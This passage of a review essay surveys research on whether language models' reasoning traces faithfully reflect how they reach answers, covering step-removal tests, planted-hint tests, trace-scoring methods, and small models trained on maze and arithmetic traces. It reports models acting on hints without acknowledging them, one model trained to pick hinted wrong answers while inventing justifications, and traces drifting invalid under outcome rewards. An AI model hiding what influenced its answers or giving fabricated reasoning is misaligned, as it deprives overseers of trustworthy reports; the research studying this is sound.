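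The steps of the last two models may still affect their answers, as results from another model in the same study show. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it wrote steps, yet removing a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and conclude that the particular steps are interchangeable. Redundancy is a simpler explanation. If someone deletes "23 − 20 = 3" from the apple trace, "3 + 6 = 9" still gives the answer. Low step necessity therefore shows that the model can reach its answer without any one sentence, but is weak evidence about whether it could do so without the whole trace.

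High scores also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest step necessity on a task with only two possible answers, labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Removing one sentence changed its label 88% of the time, and a single sentence alone recovered the label 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing would recover it half the time. The most likely explanation is that o4-mini often gave no usable label after an edit, in which case its high score does not measure reasoning. OpenAI also does not release o4-mini's raw traces, so the sentences that Basu and Chakraborty removed must have come from its visible reply.

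The weakest part of the paper is its claim that reinforcement learning explains the high scores. OpenAI also trained GPT-OSS-120B with reinforcement learning, but its step necessity was 0.3% on film reviews and 11% on GSM8K. The evidence that the task matters is better. Step necessity for Claude Opus was 35% on reviews the researchers wrote with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story, and 3% on reviews with a single signal.

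All of these tests are hard to interpret because the model would not have written the edited trace itself. When a row of dots replaces the reasoning, the model may answer differently because the input is strange, not because the steps are missing. The opposite error can occur when the model continues writing after an inserted mistake. If it corrects the mistake and reaches its original answer, the test counts the trace as ignored, even though the model used it closely. Resck and colleagues found that even paraphrasing the trace changed the answer twice as often as inserting a deliberate one-word mistake, and they ended up treating paraphrasing as a form of corruption.

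### Planting a hint

A hint test changes the question instead of the trace. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, records the answer, and asks again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then reads the trace, or has another model read it, to check whether the hint appears in it as a reason for the answer. The acknowledgement rate is the share of switched answers whose traces include the hint as a reason.

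Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which were not reasoning models. In one version, they reordered the options in worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). In another, they added a suggested answer to the prompt. The hints swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations, though plausible, rarely mentioned the hints.

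In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using six kinds of hint. Some were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours an option, or invented metadata that contains the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system, along with the answer. The hints included both right and wrong answers.

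When a model had used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average for Claude and 39% for R1. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left the hint out were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it. Traces also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

The team then tested whether outcome supervision would raise the acknowledgement rate. They reasoned that a model trained on harder problems would rely more on its trace, and that the trace would then be more likely to mention whatever influenced the answer. They trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only correct answers. Relative to its starting level, the acknowledgement rate at first rose by 63% on MMLU and by 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level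 science questions. It then levelled off, and much more training did not raise it above 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA.

This is good evidence that outcome rewards alone don't produce traces that mention hints. There is no obvious reason why they should, since the model earns the same reward whether or not its trace mentions the hint it used. The result is much weaker evidence about whether answers depend on the trace. The training may have made answers to hard mathematics problems depend more on the steps, but the team measured whether traces mentioned hints on multiple-choice questions, which they say were not difficult enough to require a trace.

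In another experiment, Anthropic's team rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test environments its traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In its traces, the model often made up an argument for the wrong option or switched to it abruptly without giving a reason.

### Wider tests of hints

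*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind of hint only reordered the options. With the other five, models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint.

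Overall, 69.7% of the traces passed, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. The kind of hint mattered more. Traces acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim about the model's own earlier answer 35.5%. However, Anthropic's team had found unusually low rates for illicit hints with R1, so the pattern may depend on how the hint is worded.

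Young also compared the trace with the reply that a user sees after it. Words connected with the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models recognising the hint's influence and systematically suppressing it in their replies. That goes further than the evidence, because the comparison matched keywords, so a trace that mentions the professor only to disagree counts as an acknowledgement. The prompt also told the models to select exactly one answer, so a reply may leave out the hint simply because it leaves out nearly everything. Still, someone who reads only the reply will miss most mentions of the hint.

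Most hint studies look only at answers that changed after a hint was added, but Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, counted every output. They gave 445 short logic puzzles to R1, such as working out the order of five birds on a branch, and added a note, marked as coming from a developer, saying that the correct answer was (A). R1's traces mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 cases where (A) was wrong (94.6%) and in 2 of the 146 where it was right (1.4%).

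The helpful cases don't prove much on their own. R1 solved 444 of the puzzles without a hint, so it may have found the right answer without using the note. Cornish and Rogers reply that the model still had to choose to ignore the note and that a faithful trace would include that choice, but this assumes that ignoring something requires a choice. They have better evidence in how often R1 rechecked its work. About 62% of traces contained some rechecking without a hint, compared with 45% with the helpful note and 99.7% with the harmful one. So the helpful note changed what R1 wrote, though R1 almost never mentioned it in the trace.

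Of the 31 answers that switched from right to wrong under the developer note, 30 (97%) had traces that mentioned the note. That is far higher than the 39% that Anthropic's team reported for the same model.

### One model, five acknowledgement rates

Chua and Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that R1 described the influence of a cue such as a professor's opinion in 59% of cases. Young got two more figures from a single set of R1 traces.

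| Study | Hint | What counts as acknowledgement | Rate for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Average over six kinds | The trace mentions using the hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | A cue such as a professor's opinion | The trace describes the cue's influence | 59% |
| Young | Five kinds, worded more explicitly | Claude Sonnet 4 judges that the answer relied on the hint | 74.8% |
| Young | The same traces | A phrase matches, or most of three judge models agree | 94.8% |
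| Cornish and Rogers | A developer note giving a wrong answer | The trace mentions the note | 30 of 31 |

The hints, the questions and perhaps the version of R1 differ between studies, but the two rows from Young differ only in how the traces were scored. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares scoring methods across all 12 models. Searching for set phrases gave an overall rate of 74.4%. Adding three judge models for the traces that the search missed raised it to 82.6%, and scoring with Claude Sonnet 4 alone gave 69.7%.

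The gap was widest for the professor's opinion. In 883 of 2,034 traces, the combined method found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not, while in two traces only Sonnet found one. A trace can mention the professor without relying on the professor's opinion, and the phrase search can't distinguish the two. The choice of method also changed the rankings, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B placing first of 12 models under the combined method and seventh under Sonnet. If an acknowledgement rate changes by a few points, for example after a new kind of training, the change therefore means little unless the same method scored both sets of traces.

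### How an unmentioned hint can work through the steps

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that omits a hint that changed the answer may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The hint may have changed which steps the model wrote, and those steps may then have produced the answer. The omission alone therefore doesn't show that the model took the answer directly from the hint and wrote steps that played no part in it.

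One study first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of hint. When a hint led a model to switch its answer, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention the hint. The study then replaced those traces with an ellipsis. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one, 60% of the time. So some of the traces that didn't mention the hint were still affecting the answer.

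Their most informative experiment separates the two routes by which a hint can act. They took one trace that the model had written without the hint and one that it had written with it, and swapped them between the two versions of the question. With invented numbers, the results for one question might be:

- Original question and original trace: the hinted option has a probability of 5%.
- Hinted question and original trace: 25%. The hint's direct effect is 20 points.
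- Original question and the trace written under the hint: 45%. The indirect effect, through the trace, is 40 points.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces did not mention the professor. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on two of the three question sets. When the hint was metadata that gave the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger. In Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, traces written under the metadata hint made the hinted option less likely.

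This design avoids much of the trouble with edited traces because the model wrote both traces itself, although one of them now follows a different question. It does not show which part of the trace had the effect. Lanham and colleagues noticed that traces almost always name their answer near the end. A closing sentence such as "so the answer is B" could therefore account for the whole indirect effect, even if the steps before it contributed nothing.

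Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is less convincing. They sampled many traces per question and measured the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. For one model given the professor's opinion, this chance came close to 90% with 16 traces, and they take the rise as evidence that single traces are incomplete for lack of space. But the chance of at least one mention has to rise with more attempts. A model that mentions the hint at random in 13% of its traces will mention it at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time. Anthropic's team also found that unfaithful traces were longer, which counts against lack of space as the explanation. By Zaman and Srivastava's own labels, only 36% of the mentions their judge reported were real, but they repeated the ellipsis test on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

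*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an Alignment Forum essay, gives a similar account of how hints work. Reasoning involves many small choices, and hidden information can bias them while every step remains plausible. The essay argues that this could produce some harmful behaviour but not complex scheming, because a long plan would need more than a few biased choices. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, which evaluates AI models, recommends treating the trace as a scratchpad that helps with long sequences of work, rather than a full account of what influenced the answer.

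If the hint changes the answer by changing the steps, the answer depends on the steps. So even if the model fails the hint test, better steps might still improve its answers. This is less reassuring for an overseer who wants to know about the professor's opinion, because the trace may have produced the answer and still show no sign of that opinion.

Hint tests are also narrow in scope because they plant one known cue and look for one behaviour chosen in advance, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for misleading traces on ordinary factual comparisons and mathematics problems, without planting any cues. They found that misleading traces do occur but are rare. They conclude that traces are better for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

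### Checking the tests against human judgement

None of these studies has an independent record of what happened inside the model, so it is hard to say which test is right when they disagree. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) instead compared several tests with human judgements from FaithCoT-Bench, for which people had labelled about 1,300 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful.

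Angdembay and colleagues scored each test by the chance that it would rank a random unfaithful trace as more suspect than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A step-removal test, similar to Basu and Chakraborty's, scored only 0.35 because answers depended more on the steps in traces that people had labelled unfaithful. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a rationalisation needs all its steps. The same reversal appeared in traces they had produced with hints, where the labels came from the experiment rather than from human readers. Strong dependence on a trace therefore does not guarantee that the trace is faithful, and weak dependence can be a sign that the model has really solved the problem.

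The title's two regimes are right and wrong answers. About 69% of the unfaithful traces led to wrong answers, and flagging a trace as unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong scored 0.70, higher than any of the automatic measures. Among right answers, the best of those measures scored 0.63 to 0.67, even after the researchers reversed the ones that pointed the wrong way. Among wrong answers, none did detectably better than guessing.

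GPT-4o-mini did better when given the question and the trace but not the correct answer. It scored 0.83 on traces with right answers and 0.68 on traces with wrong ones. Part of its advantage may come from the labels, since the human annotators also judged the traces by reading them, and a persuasive rationalisation could mislead both the annotators and the model.

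## Small models trained from scratch on traces a program can check

Researchers rely on human labels because most traces are in natural language, which no program can check reliably. Another problem is that outsiders rarely know what reasoning commercial and open-weight models were trained on.

Training a small model from scratch on artificial problems avoids both difficulties. Researchers generate every example in a fixed format with exact rules, so they know all the training data and can use a program to check each step of a trace. They can also change the traces while keeping the questions and answers the same. If the resulting models differ in accuracy by more than repeated training runs on the same data do, the difference must come from the traces.

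### Mazes with search traces

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025, revised 2026), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The final answer is a list of moves, called a plan. A plan is correct if every move leads to a free neighbouring cell and the last one reaches the goal, even if a shorter path exists.

The traces come from A* ("A star"), a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each open cell, it adds the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the steps remaining, which is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It moves the open cell with the lowest total to the closed list, adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, and repeats this until the goal is on the closed list.

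Suppose the start is in a corner at (0, 0), the goal is at (2, 0) and there are no walls nearby. The trace would be:

```
create 0 0 c0 c2
close  0 0 c0 c2
create 1 0 c1 c1
create 0 1 c1 c3
close  1 0 c1 c1
create 2 0 c2 c0
create 1 1 c2 c2
close  2 0 c2 c0
```

The third line puts cell (1, 0) on the open list, one step from the start and an estimated one step from the goal. The plan that follows from this trace goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0).

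The checker replays the trace with its own two lists. It rejects the trace if a line is malformed, a step enters a wall or skips to a cell that isn't a neighbour, the trace closes a cell that was never open, the trace never reaches the goal, or its path differs from the plan the model then gives.

The team used the design of a small Qwen2.5 model, cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters, and started from random weights. They trained models on 500,000 mazes with one of three kinds of data:

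- Solutions only, where the plan comes straight after the maze.
- Correct traces, where the A* trace for that maze comes before the plan.
- Swapped traces, where a well-formed trace from a different maze comes before the correct plan for this one.

Some models trained on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which have corridors and no loops. Others trained on mazes in the style of the earlier Searchformer project, with walls scattered at random over 30% to 50% of the grid. The tests also included two other kinds of loop-free maze, Kruskal and depth-first, as well as open caves carved by a random "drunkard's walk". The table gives the percentage of correct plans on 1,000 test mazes of each kind.

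| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solutions only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

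The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet on Wilson mazes they solved slightly more problems than the model trained on correct traces and eight times as many as the model trained on solutions only. With Searchformer-style training, swapped traces gave better results than correct ones on every kind of maze. When the team repeated that comparison with different starting weights, the lead on Searchformer-style mazes shrank from 33 points to 22. The team reports no solutions-only model for Searchformer-style training, so the evidence that swapped traces are far better than no traces comes only from models trained on Wilson mazes.

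A swapped trace contains no information about the plan that follows it, so a model can't lower its loss on the plan by using the trace's content. Training should therefore make the answer term in the two-factor formula about the same after every trace, and a better trace would then make no difference to the answer.

Models trained on correct traces did not always produce valid ones. When each model gave a correct plan for the kind of maze it was trained on, the trace was valid 97.7% of the time for the Wilson model and 81.1% for the Searchformer-style model. In about 8% of the Wilson model's outputs across all five kinds of maze, the trace followed the rules of A* but the plan differed from the path the trace had found.

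Longer searches made the mismatch worse. A separate model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of its correct plans had valid traces. On mazes that need 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of its correct plans had valid traces. Validity fell partly because one mistake invalidates a whole trace, and longer traces have more chances for a mistake. A model that gets one operation in a thousand wrong would complete 500 operations correctly only 61% of the time.

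### What outcome rewards did to the maze traces

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes, rewarding only correct plans. On Searchformer-style mazes, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct plans with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all outputs that had both a correct plan and a valid trace:

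| Checkpoint | Correct plan | Valid trace among correct plans | Correct plan and valid trace | Correct plan and invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% | 10.6% |
| 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 53.8% | 28.6% |
| 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7% | 50.4% |

Up to checkpoint 70, the number of mazes the model solved with valid traces rose, as did the number it solved with invalid ones. After that, invalid traces began to replace valid ones. Across all five kinds of maze, malformed traces fell from 31% of outputs to 22%, while traces whose first error was to close a cell that was not open rose from 18% to 40%. An outcome reward would have this effect if malformed traces usually led to wrong plans and the other error did little harm.

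On Wilson mazes, GRPO raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 79.9% to 89.6% without the drop in validity seen elsewhere. About 98% of its correct plans still had valid traces. The model trained on swapped traces improved more, from 83.3% to 99.5%, although none of its traces were valid.

### Word problems with a known structure

Puduppully and colleagues, whose scrambled traces came up earlier, ran similar experiments on arithmetic. Their problems come from iGSM, a program that generates word problems in the style of GSM8K and keeps a record of which quantities each answer depends on. One of them, in plainer words, goes like this:

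> Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

iGSM divides every result by 23 and keeps the remainder, so 39 becomes 16. The correct trace has five steps:

| Symbol | Quantity | Calculation |
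|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | 18 |
| A | Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + w = 21 |
| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | A = 21 |
| m | Organs per manatee | Q + w = 39, which becomes 16 |
| z | Organs per salt marsh | A × m = 336, which becomes 14 |

The walruses are irrelevant. The problem doesn't give the number of organs per manatee, so the model has to infer that it is the ilea plus the salivary glands.

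The checker tests whether each step uses only symbols that the trace has already defined, takes the right inputs, and gets the arithmetic right, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question. If a model wrote A + w instead of Q + w in the fourth step, it would still get 14, because A and Q are both 21. But the checker would reject the trace because the step adds manatees per marsh to ilea per manatee. The checker does not test whether a step multiplies the right pairs of numbers, so a few traces pass but lead to a wrong answer.

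The team trained models with 124 million parameters on problems needing up to 15 operations and tested them on problems needing up to 23. The manatee problem needs five operations. For the shuffled versions, the team pooled the tokens from the opening sentences of each training trace and put them in random order, leaving the rest of the trace intact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

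| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

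A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because any product that includes a zero is zero. So the models trained on swapped traces or on no trace were barely better than guessing on problems with 20 or more operations.

The 81.7% for swapped traces is an average over mostly short problems, and accuracy fell steeply as problems got longer. The model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but 30% of those with 11 and 20% of those with 15. On short problems, it had probably learned to get the answer from the question alone. Two of its traces support this. The model correctly answered one problem about bones in bass and sharks and another about lizards in a zoo, but for both it wrote the same trace about canned peas and canned broth, changing only the letters it used as symbols.

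The shuffled traces differ because the model used their contents. In one correct answer, a model trained with 30% shuffling wrote an unreadable block of tokens, followed by well-formed sentences that used two values from the block, 13 and 22. Both values were correct for quantities the model had not yet properly defined. In another output, the model took the wrong value from the block, and the error carried through to its answer. These traces were invalid, but they contained intermediate results for the problem.

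### Right answers after wrong steps, and wrong answers after right ones

The model trained on clean traces also gave correct answers after invalid traces, and did so more often on longer problems. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers had an invalid trace. This rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no visible mistake, because they parsed and their arithmetic was correct, but a step used the wrong quantity.

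A trace with such a mistake can still lead to the right answer for the same reason that A + w gives the right answer in the manatee problem. On problems with 23 operations, 377 correct answers followed a well-formed trace with a wrong input. Of these, 234 were correct because the wrong quantity or result had the same value as the right one, and another 119 because a later step multiplied the error by zero. These coincidences are common because the arithmetic has only 23 possible values and many zeros, so the 31.6% probably overstates how often such mistakes would leave the answer correct in ordinary mathematics.

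The team's counts also give the model's accuracy after each kind of trace, which is more relevant to whether better traces would improve its answers. At 23 operations, the model answered correctly after 94% of its valid traces (1,626 of 1,735) and 32% of its invalid ones (750 of 2,361). A valid trace was therefore a strong sign that the answer was right, even though many correct answers followed invalid traces. The gap may not be causal, because problems with 23 operations still differ in difficulty.

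Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, found the opposite failure, correct steps but wrong answers. They trained 12-layer models on facts about 1,000 made-up entities. The training data included individual facts about every entity but worked problems for only 90% of them, and the tests used the other 10%.

On a task that required following a chain of facts, such as from a person to their employer to the employer's headquarters city, models that wrote traces answered every test question correctly, and models that answered directly got none right. For sorting three entities by an attribute, accuracy was 92% with traces and 18% without. But when the task was to find the one entity that met two conditions, 93% of the traces had the right intermediate steps and only 1% of the answers were correct. The models had learned to write correct traces for new entities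 but not to answer correctly from them, so correcting the remaining 7% of traces could hardly have helped. Pengmei and colleagues also found that early in training, models often gave correct answers while skipping or contradicting steps, and that traces and answers became consistent only later.

A trace can also make a model seem to plan more than it does. iGSM's standard traces calculate only the quantities that the question needs. Models trained on them do the same, and earlier researchers took this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, only 40% of its traces left out all the unneeded quantities, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on standard traces. So the models had largely copied the practice of leaving out unneeded quantities from their training data.

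These longer traces may even have helped on hard problems. At 23 operations, two models trained on them scored 68.7% and 67.0%, while three trained on standard traces scored between 47.3% and 58.5%. Calculating every quantity may have given the models practice with longer calculations. However, the advantage is only a little larger than the difference between models trained the same way, and the models trained on longer traces did worse at 15 operations, so more runs are needed to confirm the benefit.

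### Why swapped traces helped in mazes but not in arithmetic

On Wilson mazes, models trained on swapped traces scored 83.3%, and those trained without traces scored 10.0%. On word problems of up to 15 operations, the scores were 81.7% with swapped traces and 87.6% without traces. The gap on word problems is small but probably real. Puduppully and colleagues report only one model trained without traces, but it beat all four of their models trained on swapped traces, including two whose traces had the same number of operations as the correct traces. On problems with ten operations, it led the main swapped-trace model by 22 points.

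*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) describes two competing explanations for why traces help. They may contain useful intermediate results, or they may give the model more computation before it answers. Extra computation might explain the maze result, since a model can process the maze further while it writes irrelevant tokens. But swapped traces in the arithmetic task also gave the model extra tokens, and they lowered its accuracy.

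The difference may lie in the kind of computation a task needs. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), He, Fan and colleagues prove that if a model's trace is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the trace's content, such as filler, the model can do no better than a network of fixed depth. Filler lets the model do more work in parallel, but it can't carry a result from one step to the next. The researchers tested this on small transformers that had to combine a list of rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. Each step depends on the one before, and a correct trace records the running result. Models trained with these traces solved lists of every length tested, up to 128, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the trace.

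That fits the arithmetic results, where longer problems need more sequential steps. It could also fit the mazes if the model can do much of the search in parallel, but nobody has tested this. Even if filler helped, that would not settle the question, because inserting tokens also changes the positions of the other tokens and how the model attends to them (*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, 2026).

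Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends on a consistent pattern in the training data. They trained models on Wilson mazes with different shares of swapped traces and found that accuracy was lowest when the data mixed swapped and unswapped traces. Models with a quarter, a half and three quarters of their traces swapped scored 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0%, while the model with all of them swapped did about as well as the one with none, or better. After GRPO, the three mixed models scored 82.5%, 87.9% and 91.2%, so accuracy among them now rose with the share of swapped traces.

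The dip shows that mixing is harmful, but another explanation for it is that the trace in a mixed data set is a reliable guide to the plan only some of the time, so the model has to learn both to use the trace and to do without it. The arithmetic results also show that consistency isn't enough, since the swapped data were just as consistent and didn't help.

The evidence that problem-specific content matters is stronger. In the arithmetic task, clean and swapped traces had the same format, and one swapped set also matched the number of operations. The main remaining difference was whether the trace belonged to the problem, and at 20 operations, clean traces led to scores 67 points higher. The lightly shuffled traces, which kept the problem's own values in an unreadable form, did as well as clean ones. He and colleagues found something similar in open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32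 billion parameters. On competition mathematics, erasing the trace lowered scores by 52 to 82 points and shuffling its tokens was equally harmful, but shuffling whole sentences did no harm. However, a sentence that already gives the answer stays intact when sentences are shuffled, so this doesn't show that the model used the other steps.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies made their tests harder in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size, whereas the harder word problems needed more steps in sequence. This suggestion is plausible but untested. The maze study tested longer searches only with a model trained on correct traces, so testing a swapped-trace model on the same mazes would be a direct check.

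The two studies also differ in answer length, and neither isolates its effect. A maze plan is many tokens long, so the model can still work step by step while it writes the answer, but it can't do this in iGSM, where the answer is a single number.

The other difference is the baseline. The small maze model scored 10.0% without traces, which suggests that it had trouble learning the task from plans alone, but not necessarily that the task requires a trace. When Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model on plans alone, it solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes, and swapped traces brought no improvement. Swapped traces may have helped the small model during training by teaching it which cells are neighbours and how coordinates work. If so, a model trained on them might keep much of its accuracy when answering without one. Neither study reports testing this, which would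 separate the benefit of training on a trace from the benefit of writing one.

### The case against calling traces thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, use the maze results to argue more broadly against treating a trace as showing how the model reached its answer. They consider this wishful and supported by little evidence, and argue that it gives people false confidence and leads researchers towards unproductive questions. Their objection concerns what users can learn from a trace. It doesn't cover research on how tokens help the model, or commands that a model sends to outside tools, which those tools must be able to interpret.

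*Performative Thinking?* (2025), from the same group, found only a loose link between the length of a trace and the difficulty of the problem, although developers have taken longer traces as a sign of greater effort. In its tests, a model trained on Wilson mazes solved five of 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, and often wrote until it reached its length limit. In a separate user study, people who saw a trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw the answer alone.

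Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. On this view, a trace has to be useful but need not be valid, faithful or even readable. They conclude that people who need to trust an answer should verify the answer itself, and that developers could let models use whatever tokens make their answers most accurate. They also advise against relying on traces to monitor models in safety-critical settings.

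The arithmetic study supports distinguishing a trace's usefulness from its validity, but it weakens the suggestion that meaning doesn't matter for accuracy, because models trained on another problem's steps were close to guessing on long problems. Kambhampati and colleagues say that no theory causally connects a trace's meaning to the answer, beyond the fact that earlier tokens change the probabilities of later ones. The theorem from He and colleagues comes close to such a theory by showing that, on tasks with enough sequential steps, high accuracy must come from the trace's content. It does not show that a person could read that content, so the objection to trusting readable traces still stands.

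They also argue that when DeepSeek's model writes "aha", this can't mark a sudden realisation, because the model's next run differs from the last only by one more token of input. That is true of every token, including the 3 in "23 − 20 = 3", which can change everything that follows. The mechanism alone therefore can't show whether an "aha" means anything, and researchers would have to test whether it changes what the model does next.

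The position paper argues that a trace need not have a meaning that people can interpret, and that any such meaning may be an accident of the training data. It does not say that traces are meaningless. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, are more cautious. They claim only that a model can produce a correct answer or a valid trace without the other, and that this happens more often on problems unlike those in training. They say their conclusions are narrower than "chain-of-thought does not matter". They did not measure faithfulness, and an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

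### The limits of small synthetic models

The models in both studies learned a single task, with a small vocabulary or a fixed set of sentence patterns, and their training included no ordinary text. A large pretrained model can already do arithmetic and explain a solution in many ways, so it may use a trace differently, or may not need one for problems that a small model can't solve without it.

A better-trained model might also give fewer correct answers with invalid traces. The paper that introduced iGSM reported a model that gave a correct answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of problems with 23 operations. The clean model of Puduppully and colleagues did so on 39.7%, and doubling the training raised this only to 41.3%.

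Checking every step with a program can also be too strict. A* and iGSM have exact rules, and their checkers reject a trace for one wrong symbol, whereas a person reading a mathematical argument would overlook a harmless slip. Neither study systematically edited traces to see whether the answers changed, so we can infer little about which traces the models used, even from a perfect record of which ones were valid.

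## Pretrained models fine-tuned on correct, wrong and minimal traces

Pretraining data already contains a great deal of arithmetic, dated facts and worked solutions, so fine-tuning may teach a model something new or only bring out what it can already do. This makes experiments on pretrained models harder to interpret, although they are closer to what developers do in practice. If a model answers well after training on wrong traces, the content of the traces may not matter for the task, or the model may still be using what it learned in pretraining instead of what the bad examples showed.

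One useful control is to fine-tune the same model on questions and answers without traces. If it scores as well as a model trained on correct traces, a good score after training on wrong traces is much less surprising.

### Right answers after the wrong facts

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) included this control in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. They fine-tuned two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on three datasets of questions that come with the text needed to answer them. CoTemp QA contains questions about jobs or positions a person held at the same time, MARCO pairs real Bing searches with web passages, and bAbI tests simple deduction from short lists of facts.

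A program wrote the training traces, each of which has two steps. The first names the type of question, and the second quotes the fact that answers it. Both steps have known right answers, so a program can also check the traces the models write.

One CoTemp question gives ten dated facts about Morus Hasratyan and asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. A correct trace classifies the relation as "during" and quotes the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. In the incorrect training data, each trace names the wrong question type and quotes the wrong fact, but the right answer still follows. After training on these examples, Llama classified this question as "overlap" and quoted a job at a Royal Air Force college in February 1959, but still correctly answered with the museum.

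The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the datasets.

| Model | Fine-tuning | MARCO | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answers only | 3.4 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct traces | 26.3 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Incorrect traces | 20.3 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 1.7 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Answers only | 33.4 | 96.5 |
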